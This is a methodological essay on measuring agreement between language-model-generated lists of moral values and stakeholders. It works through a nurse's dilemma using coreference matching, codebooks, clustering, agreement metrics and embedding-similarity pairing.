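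Cards also leave out things that a list of components should contain. When a participant offers a rule, the interviewer asks what good thing the rule is meant to protect. That would turn Run A's "professional duty" into something like the protection of patients, which is hard to tell apart from "patient safety", and the list would lose the constraint. Run B's "accountability" might not qualify at all if its only purpose is to prevent further errors.

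For most comparisons, a label with a definition is the better choice. Cards are worth the effort for a few labels that the result depends on, such as honesty and transparency here, if the answers contain enough detail to fill them in.

### When two phrases refer to the same stakeholder

Two values match if they express the same concept, whereas two stakeholder phrases match if they refer to the same person, group or thing. "The colleague", "the colleague who made the error" and "the coworker" all refer to one person, but "the nurse" could refer to two people if the colleague is also a nurse. Computational linguists call the task of finding phrases with the same referent *coreference resolution*. *Big Data and Cross-Document Coreference Resolution* (2013) describes a version that links mentions of the same entity across several documents. Comparing stakeholders across runs is the same task,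 with each run as a document.

Similar names can refer to different stakeholders. In *An Empirical Exploration of ChatGPT's Ability to Support Problem Formulation Tasks*, Ofsa and Topcu (2025) asked ChatGPT-3.5 to identify the stakeholders in a crewed mission to the dwarf planet Ceres. They compared 25 independent answers, no two of which were the same, with their own list of 12 stakeholders. The phrase "Astronaut Corps" looks like a synonym for their "Mission Crew", but an answer might describe it as the committee that selects the crew, so they compared the descriptions by hand rather than scoring the similarity of the names.

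In the nurse's case, the most important uncertainty is whether "patients" in Run B means this patient or patients in general. Run A lists the patient, the colleague and the nurse, while Run B lists patients, the colleague who made the error and the hospital. If "patients" means this patient, the runs share two of four stakeholders, an overlap of 0.50. If it means patients in general, they share only the colleague, one of five, an overlap of 0.20. Even a better matcher can't resolve this from the list alone, but the sentence the item came from might. For example, a sentence saying that patients suffer when staff hide errors points to patients in general. If the sentence leaves both readings open, the result is a range from 0.20 to 0.50.

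#### Groups within groups

If "patients" does mean patients in general, it includes the patient in Run A. One option is to match only phrases that refer to exactly the same people, which would count these as two stakeholders. Another is to replace every phrase with the largest group that contains it. This would match "patients" with "the patient", but it would also merge "the patient" with "future patients" in Run C. That loses a real distinction, since the error has already happened to the patient and could only happen to future patients.

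Whether narrow items count as separate parties has a large effect on Ofsa and Topcu's results. On average, they counted 6.76 correct stakeholders per answer, 5.24 missed, 0.20 wrong and 4.80 over-specified. An over-specified stakeholder was relevant but too narrow for this stage of planning, and many were parts of a larger party on the reference list. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, for instance, falls under "Mission Operations", which every answer included. Overlap with the reference list is roughly 0.40 (6.76 ÷ 17) if each narrow item counts separately, and about 0.55 (6.76 ÷ 12.2) if they all fold into parties the answer already named. The number of over-specified items also varied a lot between answers, with a standard deviation of 2.72, so much of the apparent inconsistency between runs may be differences in how finely the answers divided the same stakeholders.

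Folding a subgroup into a larger group can also erase the reason for naming it. *ECHO* names applicants from marginalized groups alongside applicants in general because biased data may harm marginalized applicants more. It is safest to keep each party as the model named it and record the larger group in a separate column, so that the researcher can calculate agreement at both levels. Written definitions make that column more consistent. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for ranking the harms of AI, defines its government group as including politicians, civil servants and regulators, so two coders using that definition should both assign "regulators" to that group.

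#### Future and non-human parties

Future patients can't be individually identified, so a matcher has to rely on the description. Whether Run B's "patients" includes them is again a matter of interpretation. If "patients" refers to neither this patient nor future ones in particular, Runs B and C share only the colleague and the hospital, 2 of 7 parties (0.29). If it refers to future patients, the runs share 3 of 6 (0.50). If groups match whenever one includes the other, "patients" could match both "the patient" and "future patients" in Run C, so the researcher also has to decide whether one phrase may match two.

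Non-human stakeholders are more easily left out. Ofsa and Topcu's prompt stated that a stakeholder could be a human, an organization, an engineered system or an environmental factor, but none of the 25 answers included the environment in which the crew and vehicle would operate. They suggest that the model may have learned this from engineers, who often overlook non-human stakeholders too. ChatGPT-3.5 is old, and a newer model may well do better. But agreement between runs can't reveal an omission they all share, such as the colleague's family, which Runs A, B and C all left out.

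Such omissions matter if other work depends on the list. *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025) describes a method in which a model invents stakeholders for an AI system and then judges the system's risks from each one's perspective. The judgments varied between stakeholders, so leaving one out also leaves out a view of the risks. The paper acknowledges that invented stakeholders may not capture the complexity of real situations.

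#### One party in several roles

In the nurse's dilemma, the colleague asks for silence and would also benefit from it. One run might list the colleague as the person applying pressure, and another as someone who could lose a job. Both entries refer to the same person, but for different reasons.

*The Moralization Corpus* has an annotation scheme that can record this. Annotators label each party in a moral argument by type (an individual, an institution, a social group or people in general) and by role. A party can make the demand, receive it, benefit from it or lose by it, and one phrase can have several role labels. The colleague both makes the demand for silence and benefits from it, the nurse receives it, and future patients may lose by it. The hospital's role depends on the answer, since silence could spare it embarrassment or keep it from fixing an unsafe procedure.

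Passages in the corpus also name some roles far more often than others. On average, each moralizing passage named 0.65 beneficiaries and 0.64 recipients of the demand, but only 0.10 parties who would lose by it. Readers often have to infer a party, as when a passage calls for stricter laws against racist violence without naming whom the laws would protect. Similarly, Run A's "patient safety" would imply a patient even if the stakeholder list left the patient out. An extractor should mark any parties it infers, or one run may appear to name more people only because the extractor inferred more of them.

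Language models did poorly at finding these parties in the corpus. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's items that are correct with the share of the annotators' items that it found, were between 0.20 and 0.28 for parties and at most 0.20 for values. Requiring exact phrase boundaries explains some of the low scores, but giving half credit for partly overlapping phrases raised the scores for parties by only 0.03 to 0.05. When two people instead rated whether the demands the models extracted had the right meaning, the average was 4.27 out of 5, although demands may be easier to extract than parties. The annotators also marked only parties relevant to the moral argument, so a model that listed everyone lost points. The models tested, which included GPT-5-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are no longer current.

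Other schemes use different roles. *ECHO* separates active stakeholders, who shape a system, from passive ones, who are only affected by it. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), a proposal for assessing AI systems, separates rights-holders from duty-bearers. Every individual is a rights-holder, so a person who is also a duty-bearer belongs to both groups. Whatever the scheme, the role belongs in its own column. If it becomes part of the name, "the colleague as beneficiary" and "the colleague as source of pressure" count as two stakeholders, and runs that differ only in the colleague's role appear to differ in who is involved.

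### Scoring the matcher's groups

Coreference research also has ways to test whether a matcher has grouped phrases correctly. Splitting Run C's compound phrase gives twelve stakeholder phrases across the three runs. Suppose a person reads "patients" as patients in general and sorts the twelve phrases into eight parties: this patient (two phrases), patients in general, future patients, the colleague (three), the nurse, the hospital (two), the family, and the nursing profession.

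*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) describes three common scores. MUC, the oldest, counts links between phrases, B-cubed evaluates each phrase, and CEAF compares whole entities. MUC is a poor fit for stakeholder lists because, as *Review of coreference resolution in English and Persian* (2022) points out, it can't evaluate phrases that stand alone. Five of the twelve phrases here stand alone, including "the nurse", and comparing runs is meant to find parties that appear in only one of them.

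B-cubed works as follows. Take one phrase, and let C be the group in which the matcher put it and G the group in which the person put it. *Coreference Resolution for Vietnamese Narrative Texts* (2025) gives the two formulas:

precision = (phrases in both C and G) ÷ (phrases in C)

recall = (phrases in both C and G) ÷ (phrases in G)

The overall precision and recall are the averages over all the phrases. We can use these averages to compare two matchers. One puts all four phrases about patients into a single group and gets everything else right. The other joins only phrases with identical wording, so it groups the phrases about the patients and the hospital correctly but treats the colleague as three people.

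| Matcher | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins all phrases about patients | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Joins identical wording only | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

The exact matcher scores highest, even though it treats "the colleague" and "the coworker" as different people. This is because most parties in these lists appear only once, and a matcher that rarely joins anything gets those right automatically.

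Scoring each type of party separately reveals more. *Challenges to Evaluating the Generalization of Coreference Resolution Models* (2023) adapts B-cubed by averaging only over mentions of one type. The first matcher's precision falls to 0.38 on the four phrases about patients, and the exact matcher's recall falls to 0.33 on the three about the colleague.

According to *A Neural Entity Coreference Resolution Review* (2019), B-cubed can also be inaccurate when it uses an entity more than once. Here it compares the first matcher's large group of patients with three of the person's groups in turn. CEAF can pair that group with only one of the three, so the other two, patients in general and future patients, would count as missed.

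## Assigning items to a fixed taxonomy

Two stakeholder phrases match if they refer to the same party, but a value doesn't refer to anything that can be checked. One way to match values is to sort them into a *taxonomy*, a fixed set of categories, and count two values as the same if they land in the same category. A taxonomy with written definitions and rules for applying them is a *codebook*. Researchers call the category labels *codes* and the act of assigning them *coding*.

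The three runs on the nurse's dilemma list 13 values, all worded differently. Coding replaces the 13 phrases with a handful of codes that a computer can compare exactly. Coding still depends on a judgment about what counts as the same value, but that judgment is written in the codebook, where other people can read and dispute it.

### Writing the codebook

A category needs rules for what belongs in it, as well as a name. In *Who Writes the Codebook?*, Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026) prompted language models to write codebooks for interviews, with a label, a definition, an inclusion rule, an exclusion rule and an example for every code. The exclusion rule covers near misses, which are items that seem to fit but belong to a neighboring category. In the prompt, they also asked for the fewest well-separated codes that would cover the material, and described a code broad enough to absorb most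 of it as a defect.

Here is an invented codebook for the nurse's case, with the definitions folded into the inclusion rules:

| Category | Include | Exclude | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | preventing injury or risk to patients | damage to the colleague's career (Care) | patient safety (A); preventing harm to patients (B); safety (C) |
| Honesty | telling the truth or making it available | answering for an error (Duty) | honesty (A); truthfulness (B); transparency (C) |
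| Loyalty | standing by people because of a shared bond | concern for their welfare as such (Care) | loyalty to colleagues (A); loyalty (C) |
| Care | concern for the welfare of anyone except patients | patients' safety (Harm) | compassion for the colleague (B) |
| Duty | the obligations of a role, and answering for how one meets them | favors owed to a friend (Loyalty) | professional duty (A); accountability (B) |
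| Fairness | treating people impartially or as they deserve | following rules for their own sake (Duty) | fairness (C) |
| Trust | confidence in the hospital or the profession | trust between the two colleagues (Loyalty) | institutional trust (C) |
| Other | anything relevant that fits no category above | irrelevant remarks | none |

Several of these decisions are debatable. "Transparency" goes under Honesty even though it requires more of the nurse than honesty does. The Fairness code still covers both impartiality and desert, so the separate columns for definition, polarity and the choice each item supports are still needed.

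### Comparing the sets

The coder, who can be a person or a model, assigns each item without knowing which run it came from. Otherwise, someone who expects the paraphrase to matter may settle the doubtful cases accordingly. Each run then becomes a set of codes:

A = {Harm, Honesty, Loyalty, Duty}

B = {Harm, Honesty, Care, Duty}

C = {Harm, Honesty, Loyalty, Fairness, Trust}

Runs A and B share three of five codes, a Jaccard index of 0.60. Runs A and C share three of six (0.50), and Runs B and C share two of seven (0.29). A set records each code once, however many items have it. If Run C had listed "honesty" as well as "transparency", its set would be the same.

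Researchers also need a rule on whether one item can have several codes. Tamme and colleagues let coders assign every code that applied, which suits passages that make several points. One code per item is simpler after an extractor has split a list into single components. If "accountability" counted as both Duty and Trust, the overlap between A and B would fall to 0.50 and the overlap between B and C would rise to 0.43.

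The last row of the codebook is a *residual category*, for items that are relevant but fit nowhere else. Without one, coders have to put these items in the nearest category or leave them out. Tamme and colleagues automatically added a residual code to every codebook and barred the models from writing other catch-alls. A passage unrelated to the topic was supposed to get no code rather than the residual one.

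Two lists may share a residual code even if the items under it have nothing in common. Suppose the invented codebook had no Care, Fairness or Trust. Run B's compassion and Run C's fairness and institutional trust would all become Other. If Other counts as an ordinary category, B and C share three of five codes (0.60). If the researcher drops the residual items, they share two of four (0.50). If each residual item counts as its own category, they share two of seven (0.29), the same as with the full codebook. The last option is the safest unless someone reads the residual items and finds matches. The size of the residual is also worth reporting, since a large one means the categories don't suit the answers.

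### Granularity changes the result

In the last section, a matcher that joins only near-synonyms gave Runs A and B an overlap of 0.33. The codebook raises this to 0.60 by putting "professional duty" and "accountability" in one category, Duty. One could reasonably object that having an obligation differs from answering for it afterwards, and splitting Duty in two returns the overlap to 0.33. One could also argue that loyalty to a colleague and compassion for that colleague are much the same here. Merging Loyalty with Care, while leaving Duty whole, raises the overlap to 1.00.

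| Codebook | A–B (same prompt) | A–C (different prompts) | B–C (different prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Duty split in two | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Transparency split from Honesty | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Loyalty merged with Care | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

These changes also alter the apparent effect of the paraphrase. With the original codebook, the two runs of one prompt overlap by 0.60 and the pairs from different prompts by 0.39 on average, so the paraphrase seems to have some effect. With Loyalty and Care merged, the figures are 1.00 and 0.50, and the paraphrase seems to explain all the disagreement. With Duty split, they are 0.33 and 0.39, and the paraphrase seems to have no effect. Three lists are far too few to support any of these conclusions, but the result would still depend on the categories with more lists.

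None of the four codebooks is clearly wrong, so a researcher who tries them all after seeing the lists can choose between quite different findings. The researcher therefore has to fix the granularity before anyone sees the results. One practical way is to build the codebook from pilot answers, stop editing it, and leave those answers out of the main comparison. *LOGOS* (Pi, Yang and Nguyen, 2025) follows a similar rule when testing its automated method for building codebooks, using one part of the data to build the codebook and then coding the rest without allowing new codes. If the main answers expose a real flaw in the categories, the researcher can revise them, recode every list and report both versions.

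In a study of dilemmas, the choice of granularity can also depend on which choice each item supports, since merging two categories is least harmful when their items support the same one. In a dilemma about whether to report a colleague, for example, loyalty to the colleague and compassion for the colleague both support silence, while accountability and (on its most likely reading) professional duty support reporting. Merging either pair keeps the two sides separate, whereas a category that held both honesty and loyalty would combine them.

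### Borrowed categories

A researcher who borrows a taxonomy from an established theory can't easily be accused of shaping it to fit the lists. The obvious candidate is Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which has ten values in its best-known form and up to 19 in later ones. It groups values by the motivation behind them and places honesty and loyalty together under benevolence, a concern for the welfare of people one is close to. That grouping makes sense as psychology, but honesty and loyalty conflict in the nurse's dilemma, and under this taxonomy a run that listed only honesty would match perfectly with a run that listed only loyalty.

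Moral foundations theory, with pairs such as care/harm and loyalty/betrayal, would put these two in separate categories. But it has no pair for honesty, so a coder would have to stretch fairness/cheating to cover it or use the residual category. The theory also treats care and harm as opposite ends of one concern. If the invented codebook did the same, with everything else unchanged, the safety of patients and compassion for the colleague would share a code, and the overlap between A and B would be 0.75.

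Taxonomies made for people may also lack categories for much of what models write. Huang and colleagues found an apparent equivalent in their data for every value on Schwartz's list and on the 36-item list of the psychologist Milton Rokeach. But few of the human frameworks they examined had a category for values such as "logical coherence" or "strategic thinking", yet practical values (about getting things done) and epistemic values (about knowledge and reasoning) made up more than half of the value mentions in the Claude conversations. This objection is weaker for moral dilemmas, since people commonly invoke all 13 values in the nurse's case.

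The categories in different taxonomies also don't match one to one. Schwartz's "stimulation" corresponds to at least two of the groups that Huang and colleagues found, one for intellectual curiosity and one for playfulness. An overlap of 0.60 under one taxonomy therefore can't be compared with an overlap of 0.60 under another.

ValuePrism, the dataset that Sorensen and colleagues built with GPT-4, sorts items by kind (value, right or duty) rather than by subject. These three categories are too few for matching lists, because nearly every list contains a value, so almost any two would match.

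The same concern can also appear as more than one kind of item. For driving at the maximum speed of the road, Sorensen and colleagues' model lists both "Safety" as a value and "Right to safety" as a right. For gambling with one's boss, it lists "Autonomy" as a right. Recording the kind in a separate column, next to the subject code, avoids having to choose. The invented codebook doesn't fully separate the two, because its Duty category mixes a kind (constraints on what a nurse may do) with a subject (responsibility for errors).

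Sorensen and colleagues also used an outside list to test how well their dataset, ValuePrism, covers its subject. They took 41 rights from the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, had a model find the 20 closest entries for each, and checked these by hand. They found a match for 97.5% of the rights. A researcher could test the nurse's codebook the same way, by trying to place every principle from a professional code of nursing ethics in one of its categories. Any principle that ended up in Other would point to a gap.

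### Categories built from model output

The alternative is to derive the categories from the answers. Huang and colleagues did this with 3,307 distinct value labels from Claude conversations. They chose in advance to use a hierarchy with four levels, with the labels at the bottom and five groups at the top.

To build each level, their software computed embeddings and grouped them with *k-means*. This method places a chosen number of centers among the points, assigns each point to its nearest center, and moves each center to the average of its points. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The clusters served only as neighborhoods. For each one, the software generated names and descriptions for possible broader groups, also using nearby labels from outside the cluster to avoid missing borderline cases.

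Claude 3.5 Haiku then removed duplicates from these candidates and refined the rest. The procedure assigned every label to the best-fitting group, with some randomization to keep the order of the options from biasing the choice. It then rewrote each group's name and description to fit the labels assigned to it. The procedure repeated these steps at the next level, with groups in place of labels. When the hierarchy was complete, the researchers reviewed every group and rewrote names and descriptions that were unclear, wordy or inaccurate.

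The 3,307 labels ended up in 266 groups, which formed 26 larger groups and then five. The lowest-level groups hold about 12 labels on average. These counts depend on the procedure, so they aren't findings about values. The procedure aims to shrink each level by the same ratio, which would have given about 380 groups and then 44. It presumably ended with fewer because it merged near-duplicates. A different number of top-level groups would have changed the numbers at the levels in between.

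The five top groups are practical (31.4% of all value mentions), epistemic (22.2%), social (21.4%), protective (13.9%) and personal (11.1%). These groups are useful for describing a large body of conversations but much too coarse for comparing lists. The average conversation contains four values. If those four fell into the groups independently at the rates above, two unrelated conversations would still have an overlap of roughly 0.4.

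The individual labels, by contrast, are so specific that two answers can easily express the same concern through different rare labels. Five labels (helpfulness, professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness) account for nearly 24% of all mentions, while three quarters of the labels each occur less than 0.04% of the time, or in fewer than about 125 of 308,210 conversations. The rare labels include "filial piety" and "architectural clarity", and the full set contained even more of them before the privacy rules removed the very rarest. The 266 groups are meant to bring together labels that express the same concern, but it is less certain how well they do so, since a second team might have grouped many labels differently.

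Clustering can also group texts by the wrong kind of similarity. Pi and colleagues give the example of records of tasks that groups of AI agents failed. Embeddings group these records by type of task, such as software or data analysis, but an analyst wants to group them by cause of failure, such as poor coordination. LOGOS therefore has a language model write short codes for each document before clustering.

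Within a cluster, a smaller model then classifies pairs of codes as equivalent, unrelated, or one a narrower case of the other. "Patient safety" can thus be recorded as a narrower case of "safety" rather than as the same code, and the researcher can decide later at which level to compare. On a set of AI agent failures, the codes from LOGOS matched an average of 80.4% of a codebook that experts had already written.

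Two of LOGOS's rules would be risky for comparing runs. The first extends equivalence along chains. If LOGOS classes honesty as equivalent to transparency, and transparency as equivalent to accountability, it also treats honesty as equivalent to accountability, even if the model had judged those two to be different. The second folds codes that appear fewer than six times into a broader code, or deletes them if no broader code exists. This keeps a codebook tidy, but in a comparison of runs, rare values should go to the residual category instead.

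In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) form categories from statistical correlations. They argue that theory-based systems depend on the theorist's own judgment, leave values out and adapt poorly to new settings. Their method collects value words from text written by language models and removes near-duplicates, keeping the more frequent word of each pair. It then measures how strongly 693 subjects support each value, where each subject is one of 33 models combined with one of 21 prompts that steer it toward different values. A principal component analysis, which looks for measurements that rise and fall together, reduces the values to five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality.

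According to Ye and colleagues, these factors fit the models' measured values better than Schwartz's categories do and better predict how safely a model responds. They designed the tests themselves, so others need to repeat the comparison. Even if the result holds up, the factors aren't suitable for matching items in lists. Two values belong to one factor because models that support the first tend to support the second, even if the values differ in meaning. In the diagram of their results, one factor includes "equity", "meaning" and "tolerance", so a list that names equity would count as agreeing with a list that names meaning.

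### What changes when another model writes the codebook

Having a model write the codebook saves a lot of work, but a different model might write a different one. Tamme and colleagues tested this on 668 interviews that an AI interviewer conducted in one organization. The interviews covered six themes, including AI training and employee engagement, and the researchers divided the answers into 13,166 units, nearly all 80 words or shorter. Fixing the units beforehand kept the models from disagreeing about where one item ended and the next began.

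For each of six themes, eight models from five companies read the same 15 interviews and each wrote a codebook. The prompt allowed at most 30 codes per codebook. Every model then coded all the units three times with its own codebook and three times with a shared one written by Claude Opus 4.8. Opus's own codebook was the shared one, so Opus coded the units only three times, which brought the total to 270 coding runs instead of 288.

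The table gives averages over the six themes. Alpha here measures how well three runs of one model agree. It is a version of Krippendorff's alpha that gives partial credit when two sets of codes overlap. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

| Model | Codes per codebook | Units with a code | Alpha, own codebook | Alpha, shared codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
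| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.2 | 74.1% | 0.861 | 0.861 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.0 | 74.5% | 0.861 | 0.843 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.5 | 67.0% | 0.804 | 0.819 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 24.8 | 70.0% | 0.917 | 0.909 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 60.6% | 0.837 | 0.838 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.3 | 65.7% | 0.798 | 0.821 |
| Grok 4.5 | 23.5 | 68.1% | 0.831 | 0.856 |
| DeepSeek v4-pro | 25.0 | 66.3% | 0.764 | 0.782 |

Given the same interviews and instructions, the models wrote codebooks whose average size ranged from 15 to 25 codes across models. Larger codebooks didn't reliably cover more of the material. DeepSeek v4-pro had the most codes but assigned a code to only 66.3% of units, while Opus and Sonnet, with 22 codes, did so for about 74%.

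The models also divided comments into categories differently. For comments about workload, Opus wrote separate codes for overall sustainability, working hours, the causes of workload, protected time and recovery, and stress or energy. GPT-4.1 wrote three codes, one for intensity and sustainability, one for setting priorities and allocating tasks, and one for fragmented work. These three don't look like mergers of Opus's five, so combining categories wouldn't be enough to turn one codebook into the other.

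Each model applied a given codebook fairly consistently across repeated runs, with alphas from 0.76 to 0.92 on its own codebook and from 0.78 to 0.91 on the shared one. The models agreed less with one another, with an average alpha of about 0.69 on the shared codebook and a range of 0.66 to 0.72 across the themes. Average disagreement (1 minus alpha) was about 0.16 between repeated runs of one model and 0.31 between models, so switching coders roughly doubled it even though the categories and the text were the same. If a study coded its original answers with one model and its paraphrased answers with another, that difference could be mistaken for an effect of wording. One model should code all the lists, and a second should code at least a sample to show how far the result depends on the first.

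Models were not clearly more consistent when applying a codebook they had written themselves. Five of the seven models other than Opus were slightly more consistent with Opus's codebook than with their own, but the average difference was under 0.01. The four Anthropic models agreed with one another slightly more (about 0.71) than the other four did (0.68). Since an Anthropic model wrote the shared codebook, this could reflect the codebook as much as any similarity among Anthropic models.

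Some weaknesses in the study affect these numbers. Each model wrote only one codebook per theme, so some of the variation in codebook size may be chance, and GPT-4.1 might have written a longer one on a second attempt. When using their own codebooks, the models left between a quarter and two fifths of the units without a code. Two empty sets of codes count as agreement, even though some sets were empty only because the model had left the unit out of its reply. The models also ran with different settings. In a check on 60 units, limiting Gemini's reasoning raised its alpha from 0.760 to 0.815, a larger change than most gaps between neighboring models in the table.

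The largest limitation is that no person coded the interviews for comparison, so the study can't show which codebook was best, or whether a model with an alpha of 0.92 was consistently right or consistently wrong. Outsiders can't code the interviews themselves because the interviews are confidential.

The material was also interviews about work, not lists of moral considerations. An interview unit can contain several sentences and need several codes, whereas a component in a list is a short phrase with a definition. Shorter items might be easier to code consistently because each makes only one point, or harder because they give less context. The 0.69 therefore isn't an estimate for lists like the nurse's. But there is no obvious reason why moral categories would be less sensitive to the choice of coder, and a high alpha across repeated runs of one model doesn't show that a second model would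 assign the same codes.

### When to use a taxonomy

A taxonomy is most useful when a study has many lists. The pilot study described earlier, with 20 dilemmas and 40 lists for each, would contain about 3,200 values if every list had four. Coding them takes 3,200 decisions, while comparing every pair of items from different lists about the same dilemma takes about 250,000, though repeated phrases reduce both numbers. Coding also keeps matches consistent. If Run A's item matches Run B's and Run B's matches Run C's, then A's matches C's, which isn't guaranteed when someone judges each pair separately.

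Stable categories also let a researcher answer questions that are hard to answer with pairwise matching, such as how often the lists mention trust in the hospital across all 20 dilemmas. A year later, the researcher can code a new model's answers with the same codebook and see whether that frequency has changed. For stakeholders, the separate column for larger groups allows the same counts and comparisons.

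A fixed taxonomy hides differences within a category. If paraphrasing the prompt moved every answer from "honesty" to "transparency", the coded answers would not change under the invented codebook, because it puts both in the same category. Researchers who save the original phrases can check for such shifts by reading a sample of items from the largest categories, where they are easiest to miss. They can also report the overlap at two levels of detail, provided both levels were fixed in advance.

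Items that fit poorly are harder to spot, because a forced assignment looks the same in the data as an easy one. Coders can mark the assignments they were unsure about, and the researcher can recalculate the overlap after moving those items to their second-best categories. In the nurse's case, the item to test is "accountability", and moving it from Duty to Trust lowers the overlap between A and B from 0.60 to 0.33 and raises the overlap between B and C from 0.29 to 0.50.

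When one item can change the scores that much, the lists are probably too short and too few to justify a taxonomy. Runs A, B and C give only 56 pairs of values to compare, and a person could judge all of them directly in less time than it takes to write the codebook.

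## Matching items by embedding similarity

The pilot study described earlier would produce about 250,000 pairs of values, far too many for a person to judge. Software can score them all in seconds using embeddings, without anyone defining categories first. It embeds every item and calculates the cosine similarity between each item in one list and each item in the other. It then pairs the items, rejects pairs whose similarity is below a threshold, and turns the remaining matches into a score. The pairing rule and the threshold can change the result as much as the choice of codebook did.

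### A table of similarities

Embedding each label with its definition usually works best. *MAVEN* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a framework for scoring the social values in news and social media posts, embedded each of 72 values as a name followed by a definition. Both lists need the same format, since adding definitions to only one would change the similarities.

For two embeddings a and b, each a list of n numbers:

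cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The length of an embedding is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. If embeddings had only two numbers each, the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) would both have length 5, and their similarity would be 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. A score of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

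Here are invented similarities for the values in Runs A (rows) and B (columns):

| | preventing harm to patients | truthfulness | compassion for the colleague | accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| patient safety | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| honesty | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| loyalty to colleagues | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| professional duty | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

### One-to-one pairing

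A common rule allows each item only one partner and picks the set of pairs with the highest total similarity. Here that set is the diagonal of the table, which adds up to 2.79. The threshold then decides which of the four pairs count as matches. If m pairs remain:

precision = m ÷ (items in Run B)

recall = m ÷ (items in Run A)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision and recall normally compare a guess with a correct answer. Here neither run is the correct answer, but F1 is the same whichever run is treated as correct, because swapping the runs only swaps precision and recall.

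| Threshold | Matches | F1 | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

At a threshold of 0.6, the Jaccard index is the same as with the invented codebook, but the third match is different. The codebook matched professional duty with accountability, while the threshold matches loyalty with compassion. Two methods can produce the same overlap score from different matches, so a study should publish the matched pairs as well as the score.

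Lists of unequal length can't reach a perfect score. If each of the four values in Run A matched a different one of the five in Run C, recall would be 1.00 but precision only 0.80, which gives an F1 of 0.89.

#### Greedy and optimal pairing

Greedy pairing takes the highest similarity in the table, sets those two items aside, and repeats. For Runs A and B it finds the same four pairs. It can go wrong when one item resembles several others, as in these two shorter invented lists:

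| | truthfulness | reporting errors |
|---|---|---|
| honesty about errors | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| sincerity | 0.74 | 0.30 |

Greedy pairing first takes the pair with a similarity of 0.80, which leaves "sincerity" paired with "reporting errors" at 0.30. With a threshold of 0.6, only the first pair counts as a match, so F1 is 0.50. The other pairing has a higher total similarity (1.49 against 1.10), and both of its pairs pass the threshold, so F1 is 1.00.

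The *Hungarian algorithm* always finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. It starts from a table of distances, such as 1 minus each similarity, and adds or subtracts constants across whole rows and columns. Each adjustment changes the total distance of every complete pairing by the same amount, so the best pairing stays the same. The algorithm stops when it can form a complete pairing from zeros alone. A computer could try all 24 pairings of two four-item lists, but two ten-item lists have over 3.6 million.

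A study could average the similarity of the paired items instead of counting matches. For Runs A and B, that average would be 0.70. The average can overstate how similar two lists are when they differ in length, because unpaired items don't lower it.

The result also depends on whether the software applies the threshold before or after pairing the items. Suppose the similarities were 0.95 and 0.62 in the first row and 0.62 and 0.35 in the second. The diagonal pairing has the higher total (1.30 against 1.24), but only one of its pairs passes a threshold of 0.6. If the software first sets everything below the threshold to zero, the other pairing has the higher total and gives two matches. Either order is defensible, but the researcher should choose one in advance and report it.

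#### Allowing more than one partner

One-to-one pairing assumes that the two lists divide their subject the same way. If one run lists "safety" and another lists "patient safety" and "staff safety", one of the narrower items goes unmatched. A different 2025 paper also titled *Position*, about finding themes in clinical interviews, acknowledges this problem but still recommends optimal pairing and counting the unmatched themes. *The AI Co-Ethnographer* (2025) instead classifies the relation between codes as a match, containment (one code covers one or more others), partial overlap or no match. Those labels would show whether an unmatched item is new or just a narrower version of an item in the other list.

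Another solution is to let items match more than once. *VSPO* (2025), which compares questions written to test a structured vocabulary, accepts a question if its similarity to any reference question is at least 0.7. At a threshold of 0.55, this rule would raise the F1 for Runs A and B from 0.75 with one-to-one pairing to 0.86, because "honesty" would match both "truthfulness" and "accountability".

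*LLM-TA* (Raza, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts every pair of themes whose similarity is above the threshold. GPT-4o mini found themes in transcripts of focus groups with parents of children with a rare heart condition, and the paper compares these with 12 themes that researchers had found in the same transcripts. Its "Jaccard similarity" is the number of pairs above the threshold divided by the number of possible pairs, so it isn't the Jaccard index. Two identical lists of four clearly different values would score 0.25 (4 of 16 pairs) rather than 1.

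Their results include a row that apparently compares the human themes with themselves, with scores between 0.49 and 0.58 across three embedding models. If so, 44–55% of pairs of different human themes passed the similarity thresholds. With thresholds that loose, it means little that their simplest prompt matched at least 92% of the human themes.

### Scoring without a threshold

Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022), in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, give a formula that needs neither a threshold nor a pairing. They designed it for any task in which annotators mark several objects, such as boxes in an image. For each item in one list, find the distance to the nearest item in the other list, and average these distances. Then do the same in the other direction and average the two results:

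distance(A, B) = ½ × (average nearest distance from A to B + average nearest distance from B to A)

If distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, the items in Run A are 0.22, 0.17, 0.34 and 0.48 from their nearest items in Run B, an average of 0.30. The items in Run B are 0.22, 0.17, 0.34 and 0.45 from their nearest items in Run A, which also averages 0.30, so the distance between the lists is about 0.30. "Honesty" is the nearest item to both "truthfulness" and "accountability", so it counts twice.

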